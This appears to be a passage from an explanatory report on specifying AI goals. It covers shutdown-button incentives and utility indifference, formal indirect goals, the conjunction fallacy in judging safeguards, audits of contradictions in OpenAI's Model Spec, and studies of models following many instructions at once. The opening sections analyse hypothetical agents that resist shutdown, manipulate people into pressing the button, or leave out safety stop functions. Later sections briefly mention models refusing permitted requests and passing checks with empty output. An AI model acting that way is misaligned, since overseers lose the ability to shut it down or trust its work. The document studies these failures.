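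| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent spends resources to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent spends resources to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. With a reward of 10, the agent leaves the button alone, but this balance doesn't last. If the agent wins a lottery, it can suddenly achieve much more by continuing to run, so the old reward becomes too low.

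The reward therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that cared about being destroyed would try to take control of the detonator or of the person, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives

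$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

where $U_S$ is a utility function that favours shutting down, $a_1$ is the agent's first action, and the compensating term is

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

The first expectation gives the agent all the utility it would expect if nobody pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$ whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, because $f$ doesn't depend on its second action and so can't affect that choice. The construction meets the first requirement, and it seems to meet the second and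 third.

The scheme fails the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery and could include a function that stops the machinery when someone presses the button. Suppose the project is worth 100 under $U_N$, adding the stop function reduces that by 0.01, and $U_S$ drops from 0 to minus a million if the machinery keeps running after a press. Without the stop function, the compensating term rises to 1,000,100, which offsets the penalty and leaves the agent with a total utility of 100. With the function, the total is 99.99, so the agent leaves it out. A larger penalty wouldn't change this, because the compensation would grow by the same amount. Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise requires that the AI want to preserve its switch even if it can modify itself.

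A coin toss shows that the second and third requirements fail too. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which makes $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$ equal to 10. The compensating term gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. More generally, the agent gains by arranging a press after any bad news. If a device already pressed the button after heads, the agent would want to remove it.

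The test gives different answers for these failures. However short the designers' request, an agent that maximises a score will have some preference about its off switch unless they arrange otherwise. It will also have to decide how much effort to spend on making sure it can be shut down. If it spends as much as possible, it might waste vast resources on repeated checks. The formal version revealed both problems. The coin-toss failure, by contrast, comes from calculating the compensation on the condition that nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might remove this failure.

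They also had to assume that somebody could write down $U_S$, though it isn't obvious what shutting down means for an agent that is constructing a building. Stopping the cranes immediately might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building safely could keep part of the agent running for days. A person who says "switch it off" leaves whoever carries out the order to decide what that means.

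*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) suggests giving the system a much simpler goal, to be shut down. Such a system has no reason to resist shutdown, but it might manipulate people into pressing the button, which the third requirement forbids. Goldstein argues that designers can overcome this problem. The simpler goal has no compensating term to get wrong, but it gives the system an incentive that Soares and colleagues were trying to remove.

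Their proofs apply to agents that maximise an explicit utility function, and they expected the eventual solution to look quite different. A chatbot trained on examples has no $U_N$ that anyone could read. Its developers would still need to know whether it would maintain a switch and stop safely, but they would have to find out from its behaviour.

### Goals written entirely in mathematics

A few researchers have tried to define an indirect goal completely, so that no word in it depends on the machine's interpretation. Paul Christiano sketched one such scheme in 2012 and called it indirect normativity, Bostrom's term for indirect specification. It starts with a detailed record of one person's brain and behaviour, then selects the models that best fit the record, using a mathematical preference for simple programs. The AI maximises the utility function that the modelled person would write after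 deliberating in an imaginary environment with almost unlimited computing power. Nobody has to run the deliberation, since the AI can make educated guesses about the result, much as a mathematician can reason about a number too large to calculate.

Christiano had to assume that the simplest program fitting the record behaves like the person, and that the person would stay sane and well-meaning through a very long deliberation. He later warned that the first assumption could fail because a simple program might describe a whole universe whose inhabitants deliberately influence the prediction to serve their own ends. That danger comes from the formal preference for simple programs, but any system that predicts a person has to choose among the models that fit the record.

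June Ku's MetaEthical AI assumes a complete causal model of the world and the human brains in it, and unlimited computing power. For each brain, it looks for a decision procedure that matches the brain's causal structure, gives a compact account of the person's behaviour, and makes the person look as reasonable as possible. That last condition is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said a machine would need. Informal proposals also depend on such assumptions, but Ku states one explicitly, which lets critics attack it.

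Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, uses two computer files. A user receives a question in one file and later saves an answer in the other. The formal goal locates both files in a mathematical description of the universe, replaces the question, and defines the new answer as whatever the user would have written in response. A chain of these intervals gives the user far more time to think, and the chain's final answer determines what the AI should pursue. Leake has to assume that a formula can find the right files in whatever physics turns out to be true, and that the user can pass a long problem along the chain without corrupting it.

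All three have reasons for wanting this much precision. Christiano later wrote that he didn't consider his scheme an adequate solution, but that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not be terrible if a machine pursued it without restrictions. Ku wanted to turn philosophical problems into engineering ones, and she wrote her proposal as executable code. Leake argues that, in the limit, whether maximising a formal goal leads to good outcomes doesn't depend on which system maximises it. A good formal goal would therefore stay good if the AI suddenly became much more capable. A goal phrased in a system's learned concepts might change as those concepts did.

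A machine that maximises a formula also has no reason to correct a misplaced minus sign, whereas an assistant that reads "don't not help" in ordinary language can guess that the writer made a mistake. None of the three goals includes a method for getting a trained system to adopt it, and that step can fail even with a reward as simple as the one in Monster Gridworld.

### How detail reassures falsely

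People who read a detailed plan often become more confident in it than they should. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the underlying mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They told 142 students about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked which was more probable, and 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

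People still made this error when money was at stake, though some critics think the Linda result comes from people misreading the question. In another experiment, 125 students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of the students chose it, apparently because the extra green made it look more typical of the die.

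Professional forecasters made the same mistake in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year, and their estimates averaged 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and their estimates averaged 0.47%. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

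Describing a safeguard in detail can also make success sound more likely. "The AI will do no serious harm" doesn't explain how harm would be avoided. "The AI will notice that a term is unclear, shut down safely and wait for its makers to correct it" does, so it sounds more likely. Yet it is only one way to avoid serious harm, and it requires three things to happen. If each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 73%, by the same multiplication that makes long specifications look fragile.

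Listing failures in detail can mislead in the opposite direction. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people estimated a 58% chance that a random death was due to natural causes. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. Similarly, the table of Bostrom's eight parts may make readers think the instruction is more likely to fail than they did before, though the table only spells out risks that the instruction already had.

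Legal code gives a more direct example of false reassurance. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for turning law into software, describes a study in which lawyers read a piece of code after a two-hour course. One question was whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said and nothing more. Seven answered yes in the second round, although the researchers had planted a bug, and only two of the seven spotted it. The researchers found this encouraging after so little training, but it also means that five lawyers were prepared to certify faulty code.

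Tversky and Kahneman found that the wording of a question can reduce the conjunction fallacy. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked instead how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. Reviewers of a specification could likewise ask in how many of 100 difficult cases every step of a safeguard would work.

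They could also plant errors, as the *Catala* researchers did, and count how many their colleagues catch. If each reviewer independently had a two-in-seven chance of noticing a given bug, a team would need seven reviewers for a 90% chance of catching it. That rate comes from only seven lawyers, so it is very uncertain, and reviewers with the same training may well overlook the same bugs.

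## Do detailed written specifications contradict themselves?

OpenAI's Model Spec contains several hundred rules for the company's language models, so it is a good test of whether a long written specification contradicts itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions by observing how models behave when two values conflict. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) instead checked the rules against each other.

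### Setting values against each other

Zhang and colleagues began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as national sovereignty and diplomatic cooperation. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a request for each pair that would force the responding model to trade one value against the other. They also produced versions in which the user favors one of the two values. In one scenario, someone about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. The analysis covered more than 300,000 scenarios.

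Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Each answer then received a score on both values, from 0 if it strongly opposed the value to 6 if it strongly favoured it. For a scenario $x$ and a set of models $M$, the disagreement is

$$D(x, M) = \max\{\mathrm{SD}(r^{(1)}),\ \mathrm{SD}(r^{(2)})\}$$

where $r^{(1)}$ and $r^{(2)}$ are the models' scores on the two values and SD is the standard deviation. If six models score 2 on a value and the other six score 5, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold for high disagreement. A group can't reach it unless at least two models are three or more points apart. Over 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

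Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the five OpenAI models had complied with the April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the answers. Each read the whole document and called each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and an answer passed only if at least two judges called it compliant. In 9.7% of the high-disagreement scenarios, all five OpenAI models failed, compared with 0.7% of the low-disagreement ones. If five models give very different answers and none complies, there may be no compliant answer.

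One such scenario involved a request that carried some risk but also had legitimate research uses. Under the April edition, models should follow users' instructions unless these fall into specific categories that require refusal or extra caution, and this risk was not among them. Answering would violate the safety principles, but refusing would violate the instruction to assume the user's best intentions. A clarifying question might have satisfied both, so this may be less of a contradiction than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

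Another scenario concerned a company that charges different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer emphasised fairness and the other emphasised the market, and both failed because the document tells models to take an objective point of view. The problem here is the vague term "objective", which can cause failures even when no rules conflict.

### How far the judges agree

The three judges often reached different verdicts on the same answer. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1%, Gemini with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Any two of them agreed about 72% of the time on average, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

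$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected from judges who flag answers at random at the same overall rate. The judges flagged 40% of answers on average, so random judges would agree $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 52\%$ of the time. Kappa is then $(0.72 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52)$, or about 0.42. This means the judges' agreement was about 42% of the way from chance to perfect, which researchers usually describe as moderate.

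In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 judged the response compliant because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the rules on factual accuracy. Claude was the lenient judge in other cases, so the disagreement didn't come simply from one judge being stricter than the rest.

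The failure rate therefore depends heavily on how failure is defined. If an answer counts as a failure when even one judge objects, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

### What a shared failure can mean

In a sample of 1,000 scenarios on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, at least one of the five models failed in 82.1% and all five failed in 5.1%. If the models had failed independently, the 82.1% rate would imply that all five failed in at most 0.2% of scenarios, so something makes them fail together. The cause could be a contradiction in the specification, but it could also be that the same company trained all five models or that the same judges graded them.

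Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models may reflect differences in training or ability. Outsiders don't know which edition of the document each model learned from. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4.1, one of the five models, was released to developers in April 2025. The judges evaluated it against an edition published that same month, so its training probably relied on something earlier.

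Zhang and colleagues add that comparing models' behaviour can miss a contradiction, because models that all resolve it the same way show no disagreement. They found one possible example, in which OpenAI's models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Yet their specification tells them to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and in one of its examples the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. A reader could reasonably blame the models rather than the specification.

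The 9.7% comes from scenarios that the researchers designed to force a trade-off and then selected because models disagreed on them, so it is also not a rate for ordinary conversations. Forcing a choice can make a conflict look sharper than it is. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to abstract comparisons between values, and they did so at least 48% of the time. The models Zhang tested were free to hedge in their written answers, but the requests often discouraged this.

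### Ranking rules by authority

OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* that its overarching goals are too broad to settle what a model should do when they conflict. Its main remedy is a chain of command with five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. When two rules conflict, the model follows the one at the higher level. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse because of a safety rule that no user can override. If a user asks to be roasted, the model should generally comply, because the request outranks the policy against abuse.

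Until September 2025, OpenAI's ranking gave the root level, then called "platform", the same authority as the system level, so it couldn't settle conflicts between them. OpenAI then placed root above system.

A ranking can resolve conflicts in a written specification, but the model still has to apply the ranking. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions before giving it dilemmas. The ranking rarely made the model's choices match its stated priorities more closely, and often made the match worse. They cite earlier work in which a similar method improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. OpenAI also uses its specification in training, which may work better than a prompt.

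### Checking 405 rules against each other

Xie and colleagues audited the edition of 18 August 2026. They split it into 405 rules, each with an authority level $A$, a condition $P$ for when the rule applies, and a required behaviour $Q$. Two rules $i$ and $j$ are inconsistent if

$$\exists s:\; A_i = A_j \,\wedge\, P_i(s) \,\wedge\, P_j(s) \,\wedge\, \text{no response satisfies both } Q_i(s) \text{ and } Q_j(s)$$

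Two rules of equal authority contradict each other if some situation $s$ triggers both and no response can satisfy both. The definition also requires reading each rule alongside any examples, exceptions and guidance on trade-offs elsewhere in the document. If these resolve the clash, it doesn't count as a contradiction.

The VeriSpec system sorts the rules into 32 groups of 5 to 26. Each group contains rules on related topics from a single authority level. Claude Opus 5 then reads each group five times. It may report a clash only if it describes a concrete situation, explains why no response would satisfy both rules, and shows that the context doesn't resolve the conflict. The search cost $55.62 and produced 13 candidates. Two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

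One confirmed case involves code. Suppose a user pastes in a short program with a missing bracket and asks the assistant to add explanatory comments and return only the code. One rule forbids changing anything the user didn't ask to change, and another requires working code to be free of syntax errors. Without the bracket, the program won't run, but adding it would be a change the user didn't request. Mentioning the missing bracket in a comment would help the user, but the program still wouldn't run. A defender of the document could reply that, under the second rule, code should "typically" run, which leaves room for an exception.

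In another case, a developer asks for a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed straight into another program. Under one rule, the assistant should return such output without comment, and under another it should point out false premises in a request. A warning could end up in the developer's database as part of the translation, but without one the assistant passes on the error. The rules clash only if a false sentence inside the text counts as a premise of the request, and human translators would probably say it doesn't. According to OpenAI, this edition had just clarified how assistants should handle false premises, but clarifying one rule doesn't settle how it fits with the others.

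The other three confirmed cases are these:

- A local law requires the assistant to leave something out and forbids it to admit the omission. One rule requires it to obey local law, and another requires it to tell the user about anything it omits for legal reasons.
- A user wants a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal. One rule calls for a clear statement that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong, and another tells the assistant to help with creative work without imposing a point of view.
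- A user describes putting their child at risk and then writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule allows polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery.

The last of these doesn't seem to meet the definition. A rule that says the assistant *may* be reassuring doesn't require it to be, so a kind but honest answer breaks neither rule. Xie and colleagues report that the document's developers responded positively to all five cases and began discussing them internally, but this doesn't mean the developers agreed that each is a contradiction.

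### Do clashes grow with the number of pairs?

The audit allows a rough test of the argument that more rules mean many more clashes. The 405 rules form $405 \times 404 / 2 = 81{,}810$ pairs. Ranking settles clashes between rules at different levels, which leaves 27,589 pairs of rules at the same level, about a third of the total. If root and system still had equal authority, ranking would not settle clashes in another 2,850 pairs.

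| Authority level | Rules | Pairs within the level | Confirmed clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 190 | 17,955 | 0 |
| System | 15 | 105 | 1 |
| Developer | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| User | 87 | 3,741 | 4 |
| Guideline | 108 | 5,778 | 0 |
| Total | 405 | 27,589 | 5 |

Five clashes among 27,589 pairs is about one in 5,500. Levels with more pairs did not necessarily have more clashes. The root level has almost two-thirds of the pairs but no confirmed clash, while the system level has one among its 105 pairs.

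A likely reason is that the highest-ranking rules are, by OpenAI's description, mostly prohibitions. An assistant can usually obey any number of prohibitions at once by refusing. In most of the confirmed cases, at least one rule requires the assistant to do something, such as make the code run or point out the error. If that explanation is right, adding a duty to a specification is more likely to create a conflict than adding a prohibition.

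The audit could have missed many clashes. Given the sizes of the groups, at most about 7,100 pairs of rules appeared together, or roughly a quarter of the pairs within a level. If the remaining pairs clashed as often, the document would contain about 20 clashes or more. Rules on unrelated topics should clash less often, but Xie and colleagues had filed the rules in the code example under different topics, so such rules can still clash. They found that the number of candidates levelled off at the fifth reading, but they did not do a sixth to confirm it. Their definition also leaves out contradictions that arise only when three or more rules are combined, and 405 rules form nearly 11 million groups of three. Planting known contradictions in the text would give an estimate of how many the method misses.

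A single document also can't show how clashes increase with length. That would require repeating the audit on specifications of different lengths, or on successive editions of the same specification.

A few clashing pairs can still affect many conversations. Developers often feed translations into other programs, for example, so one bad pair can matter often. But none of the five clashes comes close to ruining the whole specification. Adding the missing bracket and leaving it out are both tolerable, unlike the behavior of the GPT-2 model that trained on a reversed reward.

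### When detail removes a conflict

Xie and colleagues also ran the search on the same groups of rules without requiring Claude Opus 5 to prove the contradictions it reported. It reported 221, and the reviewers confirmed three of them, or 1.4%. Most of the other 218 turned out on a closer reading not to be contradictions. Sometimes a single response could satisfy both rules, and sometimes an exception, a worked example or the ranking resolved the apparent conflict.

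Those exceptions, examples and rankings make the document longer, but deleting them would make some of the apparent contradictions real. Adding a clause could likewise remove the Canberra clash by exempting text the assistant is translating from the rule on false premises. Any assistant that translates already has to decide whether the rule applies to that text, so the clause wouldn't raise a new question.

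Added detail helps only if the reader notices it. Searches that gave the model the entire document, with no grouping and no demand for proof, produced 25 reports of contradictions, and the reviewers confirmed none. In one, the model claimed that permission to transform a user's text conflicted with bans on certain content, although the permission explicitly covers content the assistant would otherwise restrict. A model that overlooks an exception during an audit might also overlook it while answering a user, in which case the document's consistency would not help the user.

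Searching section by section, by contrast, found only the clash over legal omissions, whose two rules appear in the same section. An editor who reviews a long specification one section at a time will probably also miss clashes between rules in different sections.

### Who decides when the rules don't?

Consistent rules can still leave a choice open. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom of whoever applies a set of principles to decide which answer is better. They studied two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, and they applied 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one each principle favoured, if either. There are then three possibilities:

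- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Between 15% and 20% of the pairs were conflicts. These conflicts are far more common than the clashes in VeriSpec's audit, but they are weaker, because two principles can favour different answers without contradicting each other. If one answer says "take an aspirin" and the other says "see a doctor", helpfulness may favour the aspirin while a principle about referring people to experts favours the doctor. An answer that recommended both could satisfy both principles, but the people comparing the answers could choose only between the two they were given.

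Even when the principles agreed, people chose the other answer in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's harmlessness dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The 21 principles came from a different project, so nobody had asked these people to follow them. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which answer a principle favours. Its own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus came from its own judgements of the principles.

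The choices people make also don't pass reliably into the trained model. Buyl and colleagues compared how people and models ranked the principles in cases of conflict. Reward models trained on the human choices stayed fairly close to the human ranking, reversing roughly 15% to 20% of the pairs of principles. Language models trained with those reward models reversed about 40% to 70%. Two models with the same written principles could therefore apply them quite differently.

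More detail can reduce this discretion in some cases and increase it in others. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would leave fewer cases in which none applies but would probably create more conflicts. Making each principle more specific might reduce conflicts but leave more cases that no principle covers. They didn't vary the list to test this.

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that no list of rules can close the gap completely, because somebody still has to decide which features of a case matter and what each rule means there. The dispute over the home-school curriculum fits this view, since the judges had the same text but disagreed about what accuracy requires. But the 218 dissolved reports suggest that careful detail can close much of the gap. For the choices that remain, Razeghi recommends that developers record which principle prevailed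 and why, as courts do in written opinions, so that others can review the decision.

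## Can a model satisfy many instructions at once?

Even if no two rules in a specification conflict, a model may fail to follow some of them in a single answer. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that increase the number of instructions in a prompt and check each answer against the whole list.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked 15 models to write short texts that met between 1 and 12 constraints. One request might call for an essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, avoids a certain letter and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". She used 36 types of constraint, all of which a program can check without an AI judge.

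Vasileva first discarded sets of constraints that no text could satisfy, which made up about 32% of random sets of four and 98% of random sets of twelve. Clashes between pairs of constraints would produce rates close to these. If each pair has a 6.2% chance of clashing, then 32% of sets of four, which contain six pairs, would have a clash, as would about 99% of sets of twelve, which contain 66. Clashes were far rarer in the audit of OpenAI's Model Spec, probably in part because Vasileva's constraints all apply to the same text.

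### How quickly performance falls

With $k$ constraints in the prompt, the average share that a model satisfies is close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{k-1}$$

Each added constraint lowers this pass rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it then predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. When given eight constraints, the models satisfy about 41% of them on average and all eight only 5.7% of the time.

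She defines a model's half-life as the smallest number of constraints at which it satisfies all of them less than half the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, has a half-life of seven, while 12 of the 15 models have a half-life of three or less.

These limits have risen quickly. The half-life went from two for GPT-5.2 to three for GPT-5.4 Pro to seven for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models went from two (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) to three (4.6 Opus) to six (4.7 Opus). Some of the gain has little to do with tracking constraints. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused to attempt about half of the satisfiable requests they failed, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5. Claude 4.7 Opus could output 16,384 tokens, four times as many as the other models, and it ranked tenth instead of second when Vasileva gave it the smaller limit.

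### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying every constraint is roughly the product of the separate chances. Her pooled figures don't fit this. If each of eight constraints had an independent 41% chance of being satisfied, a model would satisfy all eight about 0.08% of the time. The observed rate is 5.7%, some 70 times higher.

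Part of the gap comes from averaging strong and weak models. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 satisfies 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro satisfies 12.1%. If we raise each model's rate to the eighth power and then average the results, the prediction rises to 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of it.

Small correlations between failures explain some of the rest. For each pair of constraints, Vasileva calculated how often the same response breaks both, using a coefficient that is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. The mean was only 0.067, but eight constraints form 28 pairs. Giving every pair this correlation in a standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, raises the prediction again.

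| Assumption | Predicted chance of satisfying all eight |
|---|---|
| All models share the average rate, independent failures | 0.08% |
| Each model has its own rate, independent failures | 1.5% |
| Each model has its own rate, failures correlated at 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

The remaining gap probably comes from responses that succeed or fail as a whole. A refusal breaks most of the constraints at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro also put its answer between the required markers less than half the time. When the markers were missing, the program scored the whole response, including any visible reasoning, so many constraints could fail together. If every Gemini response to eight constraints had met all of them or none, that alone would have raised the average across the 15 models by about two percentage points. Vasileva's coefficient doesn't reflect such cases because she took the median across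 models for each pair.

Some constraints also depend on the same feature of the text. An acrostic on DREAM needs five sentences, so a response with the wrong number of sentences will break both the acrostic and a rule requiring exactly five. The correlation for such pairs was 0.50.

Differences in difficulty between constraints don't explain the gap in the same way. Models avoid a forbidden word about 90% of the time but almost never hit an exact character count. If constraints are combined at random, though, sets of mostly easy constraints are balanced by sets of mostly hard ones, and the average joint success under independence stays at about 0.08%. The differences would matter only if easy constraints tended to appear together, which may have happened to some extent when Vasileva removed the impossible sets.

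Single models show the same departure from independence, so pooling can't fully explain it. With five constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus satisfied each one 80.2% of the time. If failures were independent, it would satisfy all five 33% of the time, but its half-life of six means that it satisfied all five at least half the time. "Nearly independent" can therefore mean that knowing a response broke one constraint barely helps predict whether it broke another particular one, but we still can't multiply average pass rates to find joint success.

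### Testing rules one at a time

Constraints can make each other harder to satisfy even if their failures rarely coincide. If constraints had no effect on one another, the average pass rate would stay at 72% no matter how many the prompt contained. If each model kept its single-constraint pass rate and failures were independent, the chance of satisfying all eight constraints would be about 15%, well above the observed 5.7%.

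In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) examined how well testing instructions separately predicts whether a model will follow them all at once. They gave ten models writing tasks with up to ten compatible instructions and programming tasks with up to six. For six of the models, they predicted how often a response would follow every instruction. Multiplying the success rates from single-instruction prompts gave predictions for ten instructions that were off by 34 percentage points on average. The error fell to 2 points when they instead used each instruction's success rate in the presence of nine others.

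One of the programming rules limited the length of each line. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time when it was the only rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. The programs still passed their tests about as often as before, so a developer who checked only whether the code worked would have missed the problem.

Tests with short lists of instructions also predict performance on long lists poorly. Harada and colleagues predicted performance with a formula that used only the number of instructions. Its prediction for ten instructions was off by 15 points when they fitted it to prompts with up to five, but by only 3 points when they included prompts with up to nine.

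Researchers disagree about why the success rate falls. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute much of the decline to tension between instructions, which grows as the list gets longer. Vasileva found only one clear case among 601 pairs of constraints in which a response that satisfied one tended to break the other. But her coefficient would miss tension that makes both constraints harder to satisfy without making one succeed at the other's expense, so the two results may be compatible.

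### What helps

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models:

- **Planning before writing** had no consistent effect, and GPT-5.5's half-life fell from eight to seven. DeepSeek V4 Pro's half-life did rise from three to five, but this came from a larger output allowance, which helped just as much without a plan.
- **Checking and revising the answer** raised joint success by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus. GPT-5.5's half-life went from seven to eight.
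- **Making five attempts** and counting a success if any one of them met every constraint raised joint success by up to 22 to 24 points. Claude 4.6 Opus went from a half-life of three to five.

If failures had been independent, five attempts would have raised joint success by more than 50 points. The attempts differed in wording, but the model tended to fail the same requests each time. Redundant safeguards have the same weakness when they share a cause of failure. Repeated attempts also help only if something can identify the successful one. A program can do that for a word count, but developers have no such program for fairness or tact.

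Elder and colleagues also corrected responses after the model had written them. Their method increased the share of instructions that the model followed, by up to 7 percentage points when there were two instructions and up to 4 when there were ten.

Repeating the instructions can help more when they are spread over a long conversation. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment called MMMT-IF, in which requirements accumulated over as many as 20 turns. Listing them all again at the end raised the share that models satisfied by 22 points on average. Much of the difficulty there was in finding the requirements rather than meeting them.

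### From ten instructions to hundreds

Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write business reports containing up to 500 specified words. According to Kutomanov, the best model included 68% of the words when asked for all 500. Some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words, then declined quickly. Others declined steadily or dropped sharply from the start. Most errors were omissions.

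Including a word is one of the easiest tasks in Vasileva's collection, which helps explain how a model can follow 68% of 500 such instructions when models struggle with seven constraints. A model can include a word at any one point in a text, but to keep every word unique it has to avoid repetition throughout. The 68% is also a share of the instructions, so a report that includes 340 of the 500 words still breaks 160 instructions.

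Kutomanov's own test shows the same difference between following most rules and following all of them. He gave GPT-4o mini a list of word replacements to make in a meaningless text and found that the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy. If each of 38 rules applied once and the errors were independent, only 14% of the texts would have no mistakes.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports how often essays by five newer models followed every rule on lists of 10 to 160 rules. The table shows two of the models.

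| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% |
| 160 | 0% | 0% |

When given 40 rules, Sonnet 5 wrote an essay that followed all of them 24% of the time. If it had followed each rule as reliably as it did when given only 10, that figure would have been about 77%. Its reliability fell even though most of the added rules only required or banned a word.

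Eliav presented the same rules as plain text, prose, formatted lists and tables. In every format, all five models wrote few or no perfect essays once there were 80 rules. For most of the models, changing the format made less difference than moving the rules from the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, to the user's message. At 160 rules, the move raised Claude Haiku's compliance rate by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7, so developers have to test placement on the model they use.

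Prompts for AI agents already reach the lengths at which models fail. The prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, including conditional ones and rules for using tools. According to Kutomanov, the best model followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of these prompts.

### From prompts to constitutions

Under a constitution with 405 rules, a request for a soup recipe might involve only a handful, so the number of rules that apply at once matters more than the length of the document. The model still has to identify which ones apply. Training on the constitution may make that easier than searching a long prompt, but these experiments tested only instructions in prompts.

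They also gave no credit for near misses. In Vasileva's data, responses to the rule that every word be unique averaged 78.6% with partial credit, but only 28.4% of responses obeyed it fully. Strict scoring suits a ban on helping to build weapons, but it suits kindness and frankness less well, because a good answer often gives up a little of one for the other.

A response can also pass every check without doing what the user wanted. Among responses that passed a requirement to include code blocks, 82.4% contained empty blocks.

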